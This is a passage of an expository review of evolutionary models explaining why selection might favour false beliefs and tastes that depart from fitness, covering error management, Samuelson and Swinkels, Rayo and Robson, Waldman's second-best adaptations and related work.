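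McKay and Dennett also describe a general obstacle to useful distortion, which they compare to the boy who cried wolf. If one part of the brain keeps exaggerating, other parts can learn to discount it. For example, people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down make serious mistakes at first, but within days they move about easily. A distortion will last only if the part that receives it has little memory of where the information came from, or little ability to change how it responds.

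### Which false beliefs could be adaptations?

McKay and Dennett call any belief that departs from the facts a misbelief, and divide misbeliefs by how they arise. Some come from a breakdown in the system that forms beliefs. One example is a rare delusion in which patients mistake their own reflection for a stranger, and may come to think the stranger is following them. Of two patients McKay and Dennett discuss, one had trouble recognising faces and the other had trouble understanding mirrors. Other people have these problems without the delusion, so researchers have proposed that these patients also have a second fault in how they evaluate implausible ideas.

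Other misbeliefs arise when the system is working normally. A person with good judgement can still believe a skilful liar, or reach a false conclusion from incomplete information. Most of these misbeliefs result from limits that selection has tolerated. McKay and Dennett compare them to the limits of manufactured goods, such as a cheap watch that loses a minute a day when its maker promised nothing better. An organ has no maker to consult, so they follow the philosopher Ruth Millikan and look to its evolutionary history to find out what it is for. An immune system that attacks a transplanted heart is working normally in this sense, because transplants played no part in its evolution. They concede that the distinction between a tolerated limit and a malfunction is often unclear in living things.

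They are mainly interested in misbeliefs that selection favoured for their effects. Such a misbelief must have brought a systematic benefit in the past. A man who misremembers the time of his flight, misses it and so escapes a crash is merely lucky. The misbelief must also do something that a cautious policy without the false belief would not, and many examples of error management fail this test. Finally, the falsehood itself must be useful, rather than a side effect of something else that is. Some car mirrors make objects look farther away than they are, but drivers benefit from the wider view, not from the distortion.

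McKay and Dennett conclude that, of the candidates they survey, only positive illusions meet the requirements. These are beliefs that flatter the people who hold them, about their own qualities or their prospects. False beliefs about snakes and predators fail the requirement about cautious policies, because a walker who thinks "probably a stick" can still tread carefully and gains nothing from believing it is a snake. A flattering belief might have effects that no choice of threshold could reproduce, for instance on how hard a person tries or on what rivals think of her. Theorists have worked out the case of overconfidence in contests most fully.

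### An experiment on costs, evolved bias and copying

To show that people have distorted beliefs, an experimenter needs a task in which people with accurate beliefs would behave differently. McKay and Efferson discuss a study by Wilke and Barrett in which participants predicted hits and misses in a computer game about foraging. The outcomes were equivalent to coin tosses, and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. Participants guessed as if hits came in clumps, as fruit often does, and showed no sign of learning otherwise. But every way of guessing coin tosses does equally well on average, so people with accurate beliefs could have guessed the same way without doing worse.

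Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, compared three explanations for widespread mistakes: the costs people face now, a bias that evolved to suit past costs, and learning from what others do. In their model, people decide one after another whether something is a snake or a stick. Each person receives a private signal and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, learns from earlier people's choices, and usually takes the option with the higher expected payoff.

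Everyone thinks that the signals are correct with probability q. People with the bias perceive "snake" too often and don't know it, so that when the object is a stick they perceive "stick" with probability q − α, where α measures the strength of the bias. Suppose that such a person currently gives a snake the probability p. She expects to perceive "snake" with probability 1 − q + p(2q − 1), but if the object is a stick she really does so with probability 1 − q + α. Her belief in a snake grows, on average, when the signal comes more often than she expects, which means when

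p < α/(2q − 1).

If q is 0.6 and α is at least 0.2, this holds for every p below 1, so evidence from a harmless world makes her steadily more afraid. If q is 0.9, α can be at most 0.1, and her belief grows only while it is below 1/8. Above that, the evidence lowers it despite the bias. She never becomes sure that sticks are sticks, but she doesn't start seeing snakes everywhere. Efferson and colleagues conclude that a moderate bias may be hard to detect, and that researchers should look for it where people's initial beliefs are close to the truth.

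In the simulations, choices followed beliefs when the two mistakes were equally harmful, but when one was worse than the other, most people could end up choosing "snake" while thinking a snake unlikely.

The experiment, at the University of Zurich, had 670 participants in 20 sessions. In each session, one participant rolled a die out of sight to set the colour, which was red with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 2/3. The others, usually 34 of them, guessed the colour in turn, each after receiving a private signal that was correct 60 per cent of the time. Participants did this five times per session, for a total of 100 sequences and 3,365 guesses.

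The experiment varied three features, in all eight combinations. The first was the cost of a mistake. With equal costs, a correct guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. With unequal costs, these amounts rose to 6 francs when the state was red, so a wrong guess left participants 12 francs worse off than a correct one if the state was red, and 6 francs worse off if it was blue. The second feature was the wording of the payoffs. Some participants read that their income would rise or fall. Others read "We will reward you" or "We will punish you" for the red state only, which was meant to trigger a supposed evolved tendency to see hidden agents behind events. The third was whether participants could see earlier guesses.

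Someone who relies on her own signal and maximises her average income should guess red only when the probability of red exceeds the threshold given by the formula. A red signal raises that probability from 1/3 to 0.43, and a blue signal lowers it to 0.25. With equal costs the threshold is 1/2, so she should always guess blue. With unequal costs it is 6/(6 + 12), or 1/3, so she should follow her signal and guess red about 47 per cent of the time. Participants guessed red 16.9 per cent of the time with equal costs and 58.8 per cent with unequal costs. Both shares are higher than the formula implies, so participants were not exact maximisers, but a twofold difference in cost changed their behaviour a great deal without changing what they knew about the odds.

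The talk of reward and punishment had no detectable effect. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence against an evolved bias, because the wording may not have activated the bias strongly enough, or at all. The estimate is also imprecise. In the simplest analysis, the wording on its own raised red guesses by about 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 7.

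Seeing other people's guesses had no robust effect on the overall share of red, but it did affect individuals. A participant was far more likely to guess red if most of those before her had done so. When costs were equal this made little difference to the group, since nearly everybody guessed blue anyway. When the higher cost of missing red exactly offset its lower probability, some groups drifted towards red and others towards blue, and guesses within a group became more alike. In the model, too, copying could lead whole groups into error only when neither costs nor biased beliefs already favoured one choice. (Copying the majority can also correct a false belief, as later models of conformity show.)

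Participants in Zurich knew the probabilities and saw the costs on a screen, in francs. Their behaviour shows that people can allow for unequal costs without distorting their beliefs, at least when those costs are stated. It doesn't show whether people do the same in the woods, where nobody tells them how bad each mistake would be and they may decide in a fraction of a second.

### Why large groups may lose the bias

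A threshold that suits a solitary animal may not suit one whose neighbours copy it. Tump, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, simulated the evolution of animals that decide, in groups of 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50, whether a danger is present. Each animal first gathers noisy evidence of its own. It then watches the others, whose decisions push it towards one conclusion or the other, until it has enough evidence to decide. Waiting carries a small penalty.

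Selection could change three traits: how far an animal leaned towards "danger" from the start, how much evidence it required, and how strongly others influenced it. The simulations began with 1,000 animals and ran for 1,000 generations. Danger was present half the time, and the penalty for a miss was one, two or four times that for a false alarm.

When all members shared the group's payoff equally and misses did more harm than false alarms, solitary animals and members of small groups evolved a bias towards "danger". Members of large groups evolved almost none, even when a miss did four times as much harm. The animals with the clearest evidence tended to decide first and the rest copied them, so a large group detected most dangers without any bias. A slight bias among the first to decide could make the whole group flee when there was no danger.

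When each animal kept its own payoff, a stronger bias towards "danger" evolved at every group size. This bias protects the animal from the more harmful mistake of missing a real danger, but its choices can mislead its neighbours. These animals also waited longer for others to decide, and large groups of them did markedly worse than large cooperative groups. The results depend on the assumption that well-informed animals decide faster. Tump and colleagues note that experiments with real groups have not found people simply copying whoever decides first, perhaps because some people decide quickly by temperament rather than because they know more.

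The bias towards deciding "danger" in this model could represent either an exaggerated belief in danger or a readiness to act on less evidence. Starting closer to the threshold for deciding "danger" has the same effect as moving that threshold closer and the opposite one further away. The simulations therefore show when selection favours biased behaviour, but not whether the bias is in the belief or the choice.

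### Acquiring a taste for acting

Selection could also work on what the agent wants. *Preferences as Heuristics* (Mohlin and Rigos, 2024) models a person who chooses between acting and not acting and sometimes gets it wrong, though less often when more is at stake. Let x be her true gain from acting, which is negative if acting is a mistake. She may also have a taste κ, a fixed amount of extra utility she gets from acting whatever the result. She acts with probability q(x + κ), where q is now an increasing function. Selection, which for Mohlin and Rigos is mainly cultural, favours the taste that maximises the average of x × q(x + κ) over the situations she meets.

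Suppose that acting gains her 2 units in three situations out of four and loses her 2 in the fourth, and that q(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a standard formula for error-prone choice. With no taste either way, she makes the wrong choice 12 per cent of the time in both kinds of situation, and her average payoff is 1.26. A taste of about 0.74 in favour of acting raises her average payoff to 1.30, the highest any taste can achieve. With that taste, she fails to act in only 6 per cent of the situations where she should, but acts in 22 per cent of those where she shouldn't. If she never made errors, her average payoff would be 1.5, and no taste could improve on that.

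The best taste doesn't always guard against the worst mistake. If acting is equally likely to gain her 4 or lose her 1, the same formula gives a taste of about 0.67 *against* acting, even though failing to act when she should is four times as bad as acting when she shouldn't. She almost always sees what to do when 4 units are at stake, so most of the errors a taste could prevent are the smaller ones. Error management theory predicts the opposite because it assumes the agent is equally uncertain in both cases.

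Mohlin and Rigos prove that, under fairly general conditions, when a person's surroundings make acting more rewarding, the taste that serves her best shifts towards acting, or at least not away from it. They apply this to people's dislike of lying, which other researchers have found to be weaker in countries where fraud, tax evasion and corruption are common. If liars in those countries are less likely to be caught, honesty is less beneficial, and under the model people should have a weaker taste for it. The cross-country finding fits the model but isn't a close test of it, because Mohlin and Rigos infer the lower chance of detection from the number of violations.

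The spiteful fisher benefited from odd utilities only because the other person could see them. In this model, a taste that departs from real payoffs can help someone even when she is alone, because it makes up for her errors. It is a second-best adaptation, and it could outlast the fault that made it useful. If the woman in the first example stopped making errors but kept her taste of 0.74, she would still choose correctly whenever 2 units were at stake. She would go wrong only by acting when doing so reduced her real payoff by less than 0.74 units.

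## Why agents want food and status and not only offspring

People want food, warmth, sex and the respect of their neighbours, usually as ends in themselves. Since selection favours behaviours that lead to more offspring, it seems odd that people don't simply want offspring and treat everything else as a means to having them.

An agent that knew exactly how each action affected its number of descendants would only need to want descendants. It would eat whenever eating raised that number, and go hungry whenever finding food was too dangerous. A separate desire for food could only do harm, by sometimes leading the agent to seek a meal that wasn't worth the risk.

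Real agents don't know how all their choices affect their offspring. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) gives the example of choosing a mate. The compatibility of two people's immune systems affects the fitness of their children. Nobody is born knowing this, but compatible mates appear to smell good. If people who liked the right smell left more offspring, people can now choose compatible mates by smell without knowing about immune systems. They still have to learn which mates are available, which fits Robson and Robalino's division between inherited utilities and learned probabilities.

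### Accepting or rejecting a meal

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model an agent that chooses once whether to accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce. The probability of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects, and both can vary between occasions. For example, a rival guarding the food may lower p, and a drought that makes it dangerous to go without food may lower q.

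The agent receives one signal about p and another about q, and turns each into an estimate. The central assumption is that it must use the same rule for both, even if one signal is reliable and the other is worthless. This is a simple way to represent a mind with no built-in understanding of how far to trust each kind of evidence.

Success brings the agent a utility of 1 and failure brings 0. Accepting brings an extra utility of y, whatever happens afterwards. The agent therefore accepts when

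y + (its estimate of p) > (its estimate of q).

An agent has the best chance of reproducing if it accepts when p is greater than q. If it reads both signals correctly, it makes the best use of its information when y, its taste for eating, is 0. If it misreads them, some other value of y will almost always serve it better.

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, an agent succeeds with probability p if it accepts a meal and q if it declines. The value of p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent perceives it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is noise, equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The agent treats both signals as accurate, so with no taste for eating, it accepts whenever p is higher than its signal about q. It then succeeds half the time, no better than if it accepted every meal.

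When the two signals are equal, the agent is indifferent. In these cases p averages 1/2 while q is 1/3, so accepting is better by 1/6 on average, and a slight taste for eating would help by making the agent accept. As the taste grows stronger, the agent also accepts in cases where p is lower. When y reaches 1/3, the agent is indifferent if the noise exceeds p by 1/3. This can happen only when p is below 2/3, so p now averages 1/3 in these cases, and a stronger taste would bring no further gain. With this taste the agent succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time. An agent that knew q was 1/3 would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time, so the taste makes up for less than half of what the agent loses through ignorance.

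In general, the best y satisfies

E(p − q | estimated difference = −y) = 0.

The left side is the average true advantage of accepting on the occasions when the agent estimates that advantage at −y, which are exactly the occasions when it is indifferent. (The result assumes that the true advantage does not tend to fall as the agent's estimate of it rises.)

### Why close decisions set the strength of a want

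A small change in utility affects only the decisions in which the agent is nearly indifferent, so selection acts on the agent's error in those decisions, not on its average error. An agent that overrates food on average may therefore not evolve a weaker appetite.

Suppose that the true advantage of eating is 0.05 plus half of the advantage the agent perceives. If the agent usually perceives an advantage of 0.3, the true advantage is usually 0.2, so it overrates food on average. But when it perceives no advantage, eating is still better by 0.05. It should eat unless it perceives a disadvantage of more than 0.1, so the best taste for eating is 0.1, even though this makes an agent that already overrates food favour it even more.

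If the agent's perceptions were less informative, the taste would have to be stronger. Suppose the true advantage were 0.05 plus only a twentieth of the perceived advantage. The best taste would then be 1, equal to the utility of success, and the agent would never refuse food. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, since they are unlikely to have reliable information that not blinking would be a good idea.

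How much an agent wants to do something therefore depends on both the action's value and what the agent fails to understand about it. An agent that likes sex and knows how courtship leads to it doesn't also need to like courtship for its own sake.

Samuelson and Swinkels apply similar reasoning to fear. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp kills a walker once in 1,000 times and otherwise has no noticeable effect, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills twice in 1,000 times and otherwise causes illness. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but someone who wrongly thinks it is safe will almost always survive the first meal and learn from the illness. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning, and has a 63 per cent chance of dying if he crosses it 1,000 times. A fear that persists even when someone believes there is no danger is therefore more useful for snakes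 than for mushrooms.

### The steak on the table

An agent may misread its evidence about one meal more than its evidence about another. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak that is ready to eat with one a hunter would have to hunt. Migration routes change quickly and the hunter can observe the changes, so if he thinks a hunting trip is a bad idea, he is quite likely to be right. The risk of famine is more stable, and several good years are poor evidence about the next year, so he may well be wrong if he thinks food is plentiful enough to ignore the steak in front of him.

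No single strength of taste for steak would lead a man to choose well both when deciding whether to hunt and when a steak is in front of him. A taste strong enough to make him eat the steak would also send him on hunts that he has good reason to avoid. He would do better if he also disliked leaving a steak uneaten when he could see and smell it, because this dislike would affect his choice at the table but not his choice about the hunt.

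In the numerical example, the true value of q is 1/2 and the signal about it is again noise, while the agent perceives p exactly. The average value of p is 9/16 for both steaks, but p ranges from 1/8 to 1 for the hunted steak and only from 3/8 to 3/4 for the steak on the table. Knowing p is more useful when p varies more, so the agent should rely more on its own judgement about the hunt. The best push towards accepting is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 at the table. A taste of 1/8 for eating steak, combined with a loss of 1/4 for turning down a steak that is present, produces both pushes.

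Economists call preferences of this kind choice-set dependent, because the utility of one option depends on which others are available. A plate of vegetables brings less utility if there is a steak beside it, so someone who is certain to keep to her diet may still go out of her way to avoid a steakhouse. Impatience alone wouldn't explain this, since she would resist the steak anyway. A fixed ranking of foods wouldn't explain it either, though it would explain choosing vegetables only when there is nothing fatty to eat.

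Samuelson and Swinkels support this part of the theory mostly with everyday experience. Their model also allows many patterns of temptation. In one of their examples, the agent is better informed about the hunt than about the meal at the table, yet it needs a distorted utility only for the hunt. Without independent measurements of what people misjudge, it would be hard to find a pattern that contradicts the theory.

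### Too few births to learn from

Arthur Robson argued in 2001 that even a long-lived agent would have too little data to correct its own misunderstandings by noticing which foods or habits lead to more offspring. Robson and Robalino give a simple version of the argument. Option A brings two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B brings two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. An agent that wants only offspring tries each option once, commits to whichever did better, and tosses a coin if they tie. It will choose the worse option one time in three.

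After the trial, this agent can expect 1.56 offspring from its chosen option. An agent born with a preference for A can expect 1.67, so its descendants will spread. More trials would help only slowly. After trying each option three times, an agent would have had nine offspring on average and would still choose wrongly about one time in five. But in a population of constant size, a couple has only about two surviving offspring in a lifetime.

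An inherited preference draws on the results of a great many ancestors' lives, so it suits things whose effects on reproduction are stable. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, mention status as an example. Gaining it may mean hiding food in one setting and acquiring an education in another, and these methods change too quickly for selection to produce a taste for each. Selection can produce a taste for status itself and leave the individual to work out how to get it. (People may also care about what others have because other people's choices carry information.)

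### When tastes and local knowledge combine perfectly

In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, the best taste removed only part of the loss, but Rayo and Robson describe conditions under which tastes can remove all of it. In their model, an agent chooses an action x, such as how much food to store, and its fitness depends on x and on an unknown state of the world. One piece of evidence about that state, called s, comes from conditions that have stayed constant over evolutionary time, and selection can shape the agent's utility to fit it. The other piece, t, is local, and only the agent observes it.

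Suppose that fitness falls with the square of the distance between the amount stored and the best amount. The evidence from evolutionary history points to 10 kilograms and the local signs point to 20. If the historical evidence is three times as precise, the best estimate from both is (3 × 10 + 20)/4 = 12.5. The agent doesn't have the historical evidence, so it believes that 20 is best. It will nevertheless store 12.5 kilograms if its utility is

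fitness − 3(x − 10)²,

which adds to its concern for fitness a taste for storing close to 10. The same taste works whatever the local signs are. If they pointed to 30 kilograms, the agent would store 15, which would again be the best amount given both kinds of evidence. In general, if the historical evidence supplies a share λ of the total precision, the weight on the taste is λ/(1 − λ). The taste disappears when the agent's own evidence is far more precise, and dominates when it is far less precise.

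This agent satisfies its taste even though it believes that doing so means having fewer offspring. It still ends up with as many offspring as an agent with both kinds of evidence could expect to have.

Rayo and Robson prove that a taste added to fitness achieves this whenever certain conditions hold. Fitness must show diminishing returns to the actions. A higher state must make more of every action worthwhile, and doing more of one action must never reduce the benefit of doing more of another. Higher values of s and t must both point to a higher state. These conditions are specific to the theorem. The result also depends on three more basic assumptions:

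- The agent interprets its local evidence correctly and lacks only the historical evidence.
- Selection can give the taste whatever shape is needed, with a different strength for every possible amount of the action.
- The agent maximises its expected utility without error.

The exchange formula for compensating utilities leads to the same conclusion. An agent that lacks the historical evidence is like the animal that started from the wrong probability of a predator but knew what tall grass meant. If the historical evidence and the evidence the agent does have are independent given the state, the agent will choose correctly when its utility in each state is its fitness multiplied by the probability of the historical evidence in that state.

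Samuelson and Swinkels's agent is more like the animal that thought tall grass had nothing to do with predators. It misreads the evidence in front of it, and selection can change only the utility of accepting a meal. Together, these two restrictions make its taste only a second-best adaptation. In the example where q was 1/3 and the signal about it was noise, a richer utility function would have solved the problem. If the agent got no utility from success after rejecting a meal, and lost 1/3 by accepting one, it would ignore the noise and accept exactly when p was above 1/3. But it would also ignore any good evidence it had, on other occasions, about the consequences of going without food.

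Rayo and Robson illustrate their theory with a hiker crossing Baffin Island. She worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall because she has to cross so many. A strong inherited fear of bears does little harm, because she rarely has a good reason to approach one, whatever the local circumstances. But she often has good reason to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on things that only she can see. This is an anecdote, not a test, but it shows how a fear could be out of proportion to the danger without being a mistake.

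### Wanting something and enjoying it

People who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, mainly because of the weather. People who live there are no happier than people elsewhere, according to a 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman. Psychologists describe this as a difference between decision utility, which drives the choice, and experienced utility, the satisfaction that follows.

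Robson and Samuelson show how selection could separate utility from fitness if brains have two physical limits. A brain can produce only a limited range of utility, here from 0 to 1, and the agent can't reliably tell two options apart when their utilities are very close. If utility rose evenly over every level of fitness the agent might ever reach, the options it faced at any one time would have nearly equal utilities, and it would often choose wrongly. It does better if utility rises steeply over the levels of fitness its current choice is likely to produce. In the extreme case, utility is 0 below some cut-off and 1 above it.

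The agent makes two choices, one after the other. Suppose the best choices bring an average of 10 units of fitness in each period, give or take luck. At the first choice, the most useful cut-off between success and failure is a total of 20. If the first period then brings 15, the agent can expect a total of around 25, so the most useful cut-off for the second choice rises to 25. If the second period brings 8, the agent experiences the total of 23 as a failure, though it would have counted it as a success when it first chose. If the two periods had brought 6 and 12 instead, the cut-off would have fallen to 16, and the agent would have been satisfied with a total of 18, which it had once expected to find disappointing.

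This works only if the agent does not foresee that its cut-off will move. If it did, it would expect an even chance of satisfaction whatever it chose first, so it would have no reason to choose well. In this model, selection shapes utilities and beliefs together, because the shifting utility leads to good choices only if the agent has a false belief about its future satisfaction.

Higher totals still bring more satisfaction on average than lower ones, though the difference is smaller than the agent expects. Robson and Samuelson support the first limit with evidence that the response of neurons in the brain's pleasure centres stops increasing once stimulation is high enough. However, their agent lives for only two periods. Someone who had moved house several times might learn that the satisfaction fades, and the model doesn't explain why she would still expect too much.

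### Do stronger wants go with greater fitness?

In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) use the name "Gap Theory" for Samuelson and Swinkels's idea that utilities fill the gap between what agents expect an action to contribute to their fitness and what it does contribute. They broadly accept the theory, but accuse its supporters of concluding that how much agents like an action is unrelated to how much it adds to fitness. They point out that this doesn't follow, because if agents underestimate both the benefits of good actions and the harm of bad ones, the utilities that fill the gaps will be positive for good actions and negative for bad ones.

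The logic is correct, but few economists seem to hold the view it attacks. Samuelson and Swinkels write that valuable actions will tend to have high utility. Rayo and Robson reject the common view that the strength of a preference is proportional to its object's contribution to fitness, calling it "inaccurate" in one version of their abstract and "incomplete" in another. But preferences can still be stronger for objects that contribute more to fitness, even if the relationship isn't proportional.

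Korb and Brumley also simulated agents on a 41-by-41 grid, each choosing between two actions with fixed chances of producing an offspring. Offspring inherited their parent's taste for the first action, with small mutations. In one experiment, the agents' estimates of the actions' chances could not evolve. The correlation between an agent's taste and its number of offspring was about 0.012 when agents underestimated the first action's chance, −0.0125 when they overestimated it, and close to zero when they estimated it correctly. Korb and Brumley predicted these signs, but correlations this small account for less than 0.02 per cent of the variation in number of offspring.

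A second experiment varied which trait evolved first. Among agents that initially underestimated the first action, the average taste for it reached 0.84 when tastes began evolving before estimates, but only 0.40 when estimates began first. Korb and Brumley suggest that feelings also came first in the history of life, because they are quick and need no memory. In their account, animals whose feelings reduced their fitness died out, so tastes already correlated with fitness when prediction evolved. They call this speculative but highly plausible.

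The simulation is a poor test of the Gap Theory itself. Agents that overestimated the first action, and could not correct their estimates, still evolved a strong taste for it, averaging 0.72, although a utility that exactly filled the gap would have been negative. This is probably because the chances of success never changed during a run, so any taste strong enough to make agents always choose the better action worked equally well. Samuelson and Swinkels had set this case aside as trivial, since selection need only reward the right action.

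### Vromen's criticism of Robson

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen examines several of Robson's papers, including *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), and finds their evolutionary story unconvincing. In one paper, Robson models our ancestors as choosing between two gambles that they can try repeatedly. Vromen objects that Robson offers no evidence that they ever faced such a choice.

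Vromen next objects that Robson assumes what he sets out to explain. Robson's agent tries the two gambles in turn, keeps a running total of how much more utility one has brought than the other, and commits to the one that is ahead once the difference is large enough. So it must already have utilities and a good memory. Vromen imagines a simpler agent that repeats a gamble if the last result was satisfying and otherwise switches. This agent has the same utilities but may keep switching for ever. Vromen concludes that Robson has shown the advantage of being clever for an agent that already has utilities, but not the advantage of having them.

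Vromen also thinks that Robson chose too weak an alternative to agents with utilities, namely automata whose every choice is genetically fixed. Robson argues that the automata need more wiring because they need an instruction for each pair of options, while agents with utilities need only one utility for each option. With 100 options, that means 4,950 instructions compared with 100 utilities. Vromen replies that an automaton need not work through pairs, and that Robson confuses what it takes to evolve a brain with what it takes to run one.

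Vromen sees a more serious rival in the view, favoured by evolutionary psychologists, that the mind is made up of many specialised mechanisms. They argue, for example, that people reason better about a logical rule when the task is to catch someone cheating on a social agreement. Such a mind can behave flexibly without a general ability to compare utilities, because different circumstances trigger different mechanisms. Its desires and beliefs are also intertwined, since one mechanism may produce both.

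If minds are like this, the division in these models between inherited wants and learned beliefs is at best a simplification. The small-sample argument still holds, however, because a specialised mechanism that had to learn from births would have as little data as a general one. It too would need a more frequent sign of success, such as the taste of food. Vromen himself accepts that Robson's conclusions may turn out to be right.

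### Why not better beliefs instead?

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that a taste is much easier to evolve than an understanding, although selection could in principle have given agents the missing knowledge and left them wanting only offspring. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection will favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the effect of carrots on health. To produce the same behaviour through belief, a brain would need built-in knowledge of vitamin A, what it does in the body, and how that affects reproduction. Evolution would have to get far more things right by trial and error. They note that a fairly complete description of basic grammar, of which people do seem to have some innate knowledge, would fit in a couple of dozen pages, whereas a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands.

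They also show that if the agent must use the same rule for every signal, a better rule for interpreting signals would not remove the need for tastes. With no taste for eating, the agent in their example accepts whenever the signal about p is higher than the signal about q, and no single rule that gives higher estimates for higher signals can change that. If selection could give the agent a separate rule for each kind of signal, it would not need tastes to solve this problem. Their conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that selection can adjust tastes more finely than beliefs.

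That assumption is plausible for vitamin A but less so for simpler facts. Rayo and Robson cite experiments by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes, but not flowers, by watching a frightened monkey. One could describe these monkeys as inheriting either a distaste for snakes that needs a trigger or an expectation that snakes are dangerous, which a little evidence confirms. A belief as simple as "snakes are dangerous" seems no harder to build into a brain than the distaste.

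In Rayo and Robson's model, an agent born with the historical evidence would do exactly as well as one born with the right taste. They dismiss inherited knowledge as unrealistic, and suggest that evolution's use of utility, instead of more direct methods that would have given the same result, may be a harmless historical accident.

The order in which the traits evolved could explain such an accident. Suppose the taste for storing close to 10 kilograms evolved first. A mutant born knowing the historical evidence would then be like the animal that learned the true risk but kept its corrected utilities. It would correctly believe that 12.5 kilograms is best, but its taste would lead it to store about 10.6, so it would do worse than its ignorant neighbours.

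Advice from Samuelson and Swinkels has the same problem. They suggest that people should treat a strong gut feeling as evidence unless conditions have clearly changed since their ancestors' time, because the feeling may reflect what worked then. But a person who revises her beliefs to fit the feeling, and then also lets it sway her choice, gives it too much weight.

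## When false beliefs are selected

The mutant that knew how much food to store did worse than its neighbours because it had inherited the same taste that made up for their ignorance. Selection can preserve a false belief in this way, and sometimes spread one. When an agent acts alone, a false belief can give it an advantage only by making up for some other fault. In a game, a false belief can also give an agent an advantage through the way other players respond to it.

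### Two faults that protect each other

Waldman (1994) argues in *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection* that human errors are often systematic because, when offspring inherit from two parents, selection can settle on a second-best adaptation and stay there. In his set-up, as *Mentors and Recombinators* (2022) describes it, each agent has two biases, for example some degree of overconfidence and of dislike for work. A pair of biases can be stable if each is the best available given the other.

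Suppose effort x adds 100x units of fitness and subtracts 50x². Fitness is highest at x = 1, where it equals 50. Someone with an inflated view of her ability believes effort adds 150x, and someone with an excessive dislike of effort feels the loss as 80x². The table shows each person's fitness when she chooses the effort that seems best to her.

| | Ordinary dislike of effort | Excessive dislike of effort |
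|---|---|---|
| Accurate view of ability | 50 | 43.0 |
| Inflated view of ability | 37.5 | 49.8 |

If everyone has both faults, a mutant who loses only the inflated view falls from 49.8 to 43.0 because she works too little, and one who loses only the excessive dislike falls to 37.5 because she works too much. Someone with neither fault would do slightly better than everyone else.

If children copied a single parent, that faultless person's descendants would inherit both corrections together and slowly take over. Inheritance from two parents often separates the corrections. If a child takes each trait from either parent with equal chance, only a quarter of her children with an ordinary mate will lack both faults, while half will have just one fault and do badly. In a population of constant size each person has about two children, so she leaves an average of 0.5 faultless children. The faultless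 combination would have to be about twice as successful as the ordinary one to spread while it is rare, but here it is less than half a per cent better.

*Mentors and Recombinators* compares genes in this position to players in a game who all want the same outcome but can get stuck at a combination that no single change improves. The paper also reports an extension by Frenkel and colleagues (2018), who let each bias take any strength instead of a few fixed ones. Second-best adaptations then no longer exist, but biases that roughly compensate for each other can persist for a long time. In the example, a person who thought that effort brought 160x would choose exactly the right effort while keeping both faults, so the faultless person would lose her small advantage.

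The table also shows that neither fault could spread alone in a population without faults, since each lowers fitness when the other is absent. Waldman's result explains why a pair of faults persists, but not how the first one became established. That could have happened in an earlier environment where the fault did no harm.

### Patches that leave the fault in place

Jeffrey Ely's *Kludged* (2011) is about how such faults build up. In engineering, a kludge is a clumsy repair that compensates for a basic design fault without removing it. Ely argues that evolution tends to produce kludges, and that the underlying faults can persist however long evolution continues.

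Selection works with small changes, and a patch is often a smaller change than a repair. Other traits then adapt to the patch, so a repair that would have needed one mutation now needs several at once. If each change arises in one birth in 10,000, two arise together in one birth in 100 million, and three in one in a trillion. This obstacle would exist even without sexual inheritance. The animal with a false belief about predators and matching utilities has one patch. If its choice of nest site and its way of raising young had also adapted to the exaggerated dread, correcting the belief would mean changing all of them.

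Evolution can compensate for a false belief by changing how agents act on what they perceive, without changing their utilities. *Evolution of Perceptions and Play* (Acemoglu and Yildiz, 2001) describes a choice between A and B in which everyone who chooses B dies, and a population that mistakenly perceives B as better. Agents who choose what seems better to them die out, while those who choose what seems worse survive and do as well as agents who see the truth and act on it.

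Acemoglu and Yildiz prove two results for an agent acting alone. If agents always choose what seems best to them, only perceptions that lead to the right choices survive. If the step from perception to action can also evolve, every combination that leads to the right choices survives, including many with false perceptions. For example, some people may regard a worthwhile risk as too dangerous and others as fun, but both will take it.

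An error that makes two situations look the same is harder to undo, because an agent must act the same way in both. A second observer can help. In another of their examples, two agents must match their action to one of three states, A, B or C. One mistakes B for A and the other mistakes it for C. If each can see what the other perceives, both can act correctly in all three states, because they disagree only when the state is B.

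If the surviving agent reliably acts against its perception, it is hard to say why that perception counts as a belief. On the as-if reading, the agent simply believes that A is better. Acemoglu and Yildiz mean perceptions that can be observed separately from the choice, for instance in interviews or laboratory tasks. They conclude that biases found in experiments need not lead to bad decisions where fitness is at stake. This is plausible for choices that people have faced for many generations, but a correction that evolved for those choices does not protect people when the choice is new.

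### Distorted probabilities as a correction

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a taste made up for a misreading of the evidence, but a false belief can also make up for a distorted taste. When people choose between gambles, they tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Each additional dollar gained or lost also matters less to them than the one before. Both patterns are part of prospect theory, a widely used description of choice under risk. Florian Herold and Nick Netzer argue in *Second-best probability weighting* (2023) that the distorted probabilities compensate for the distorted values.

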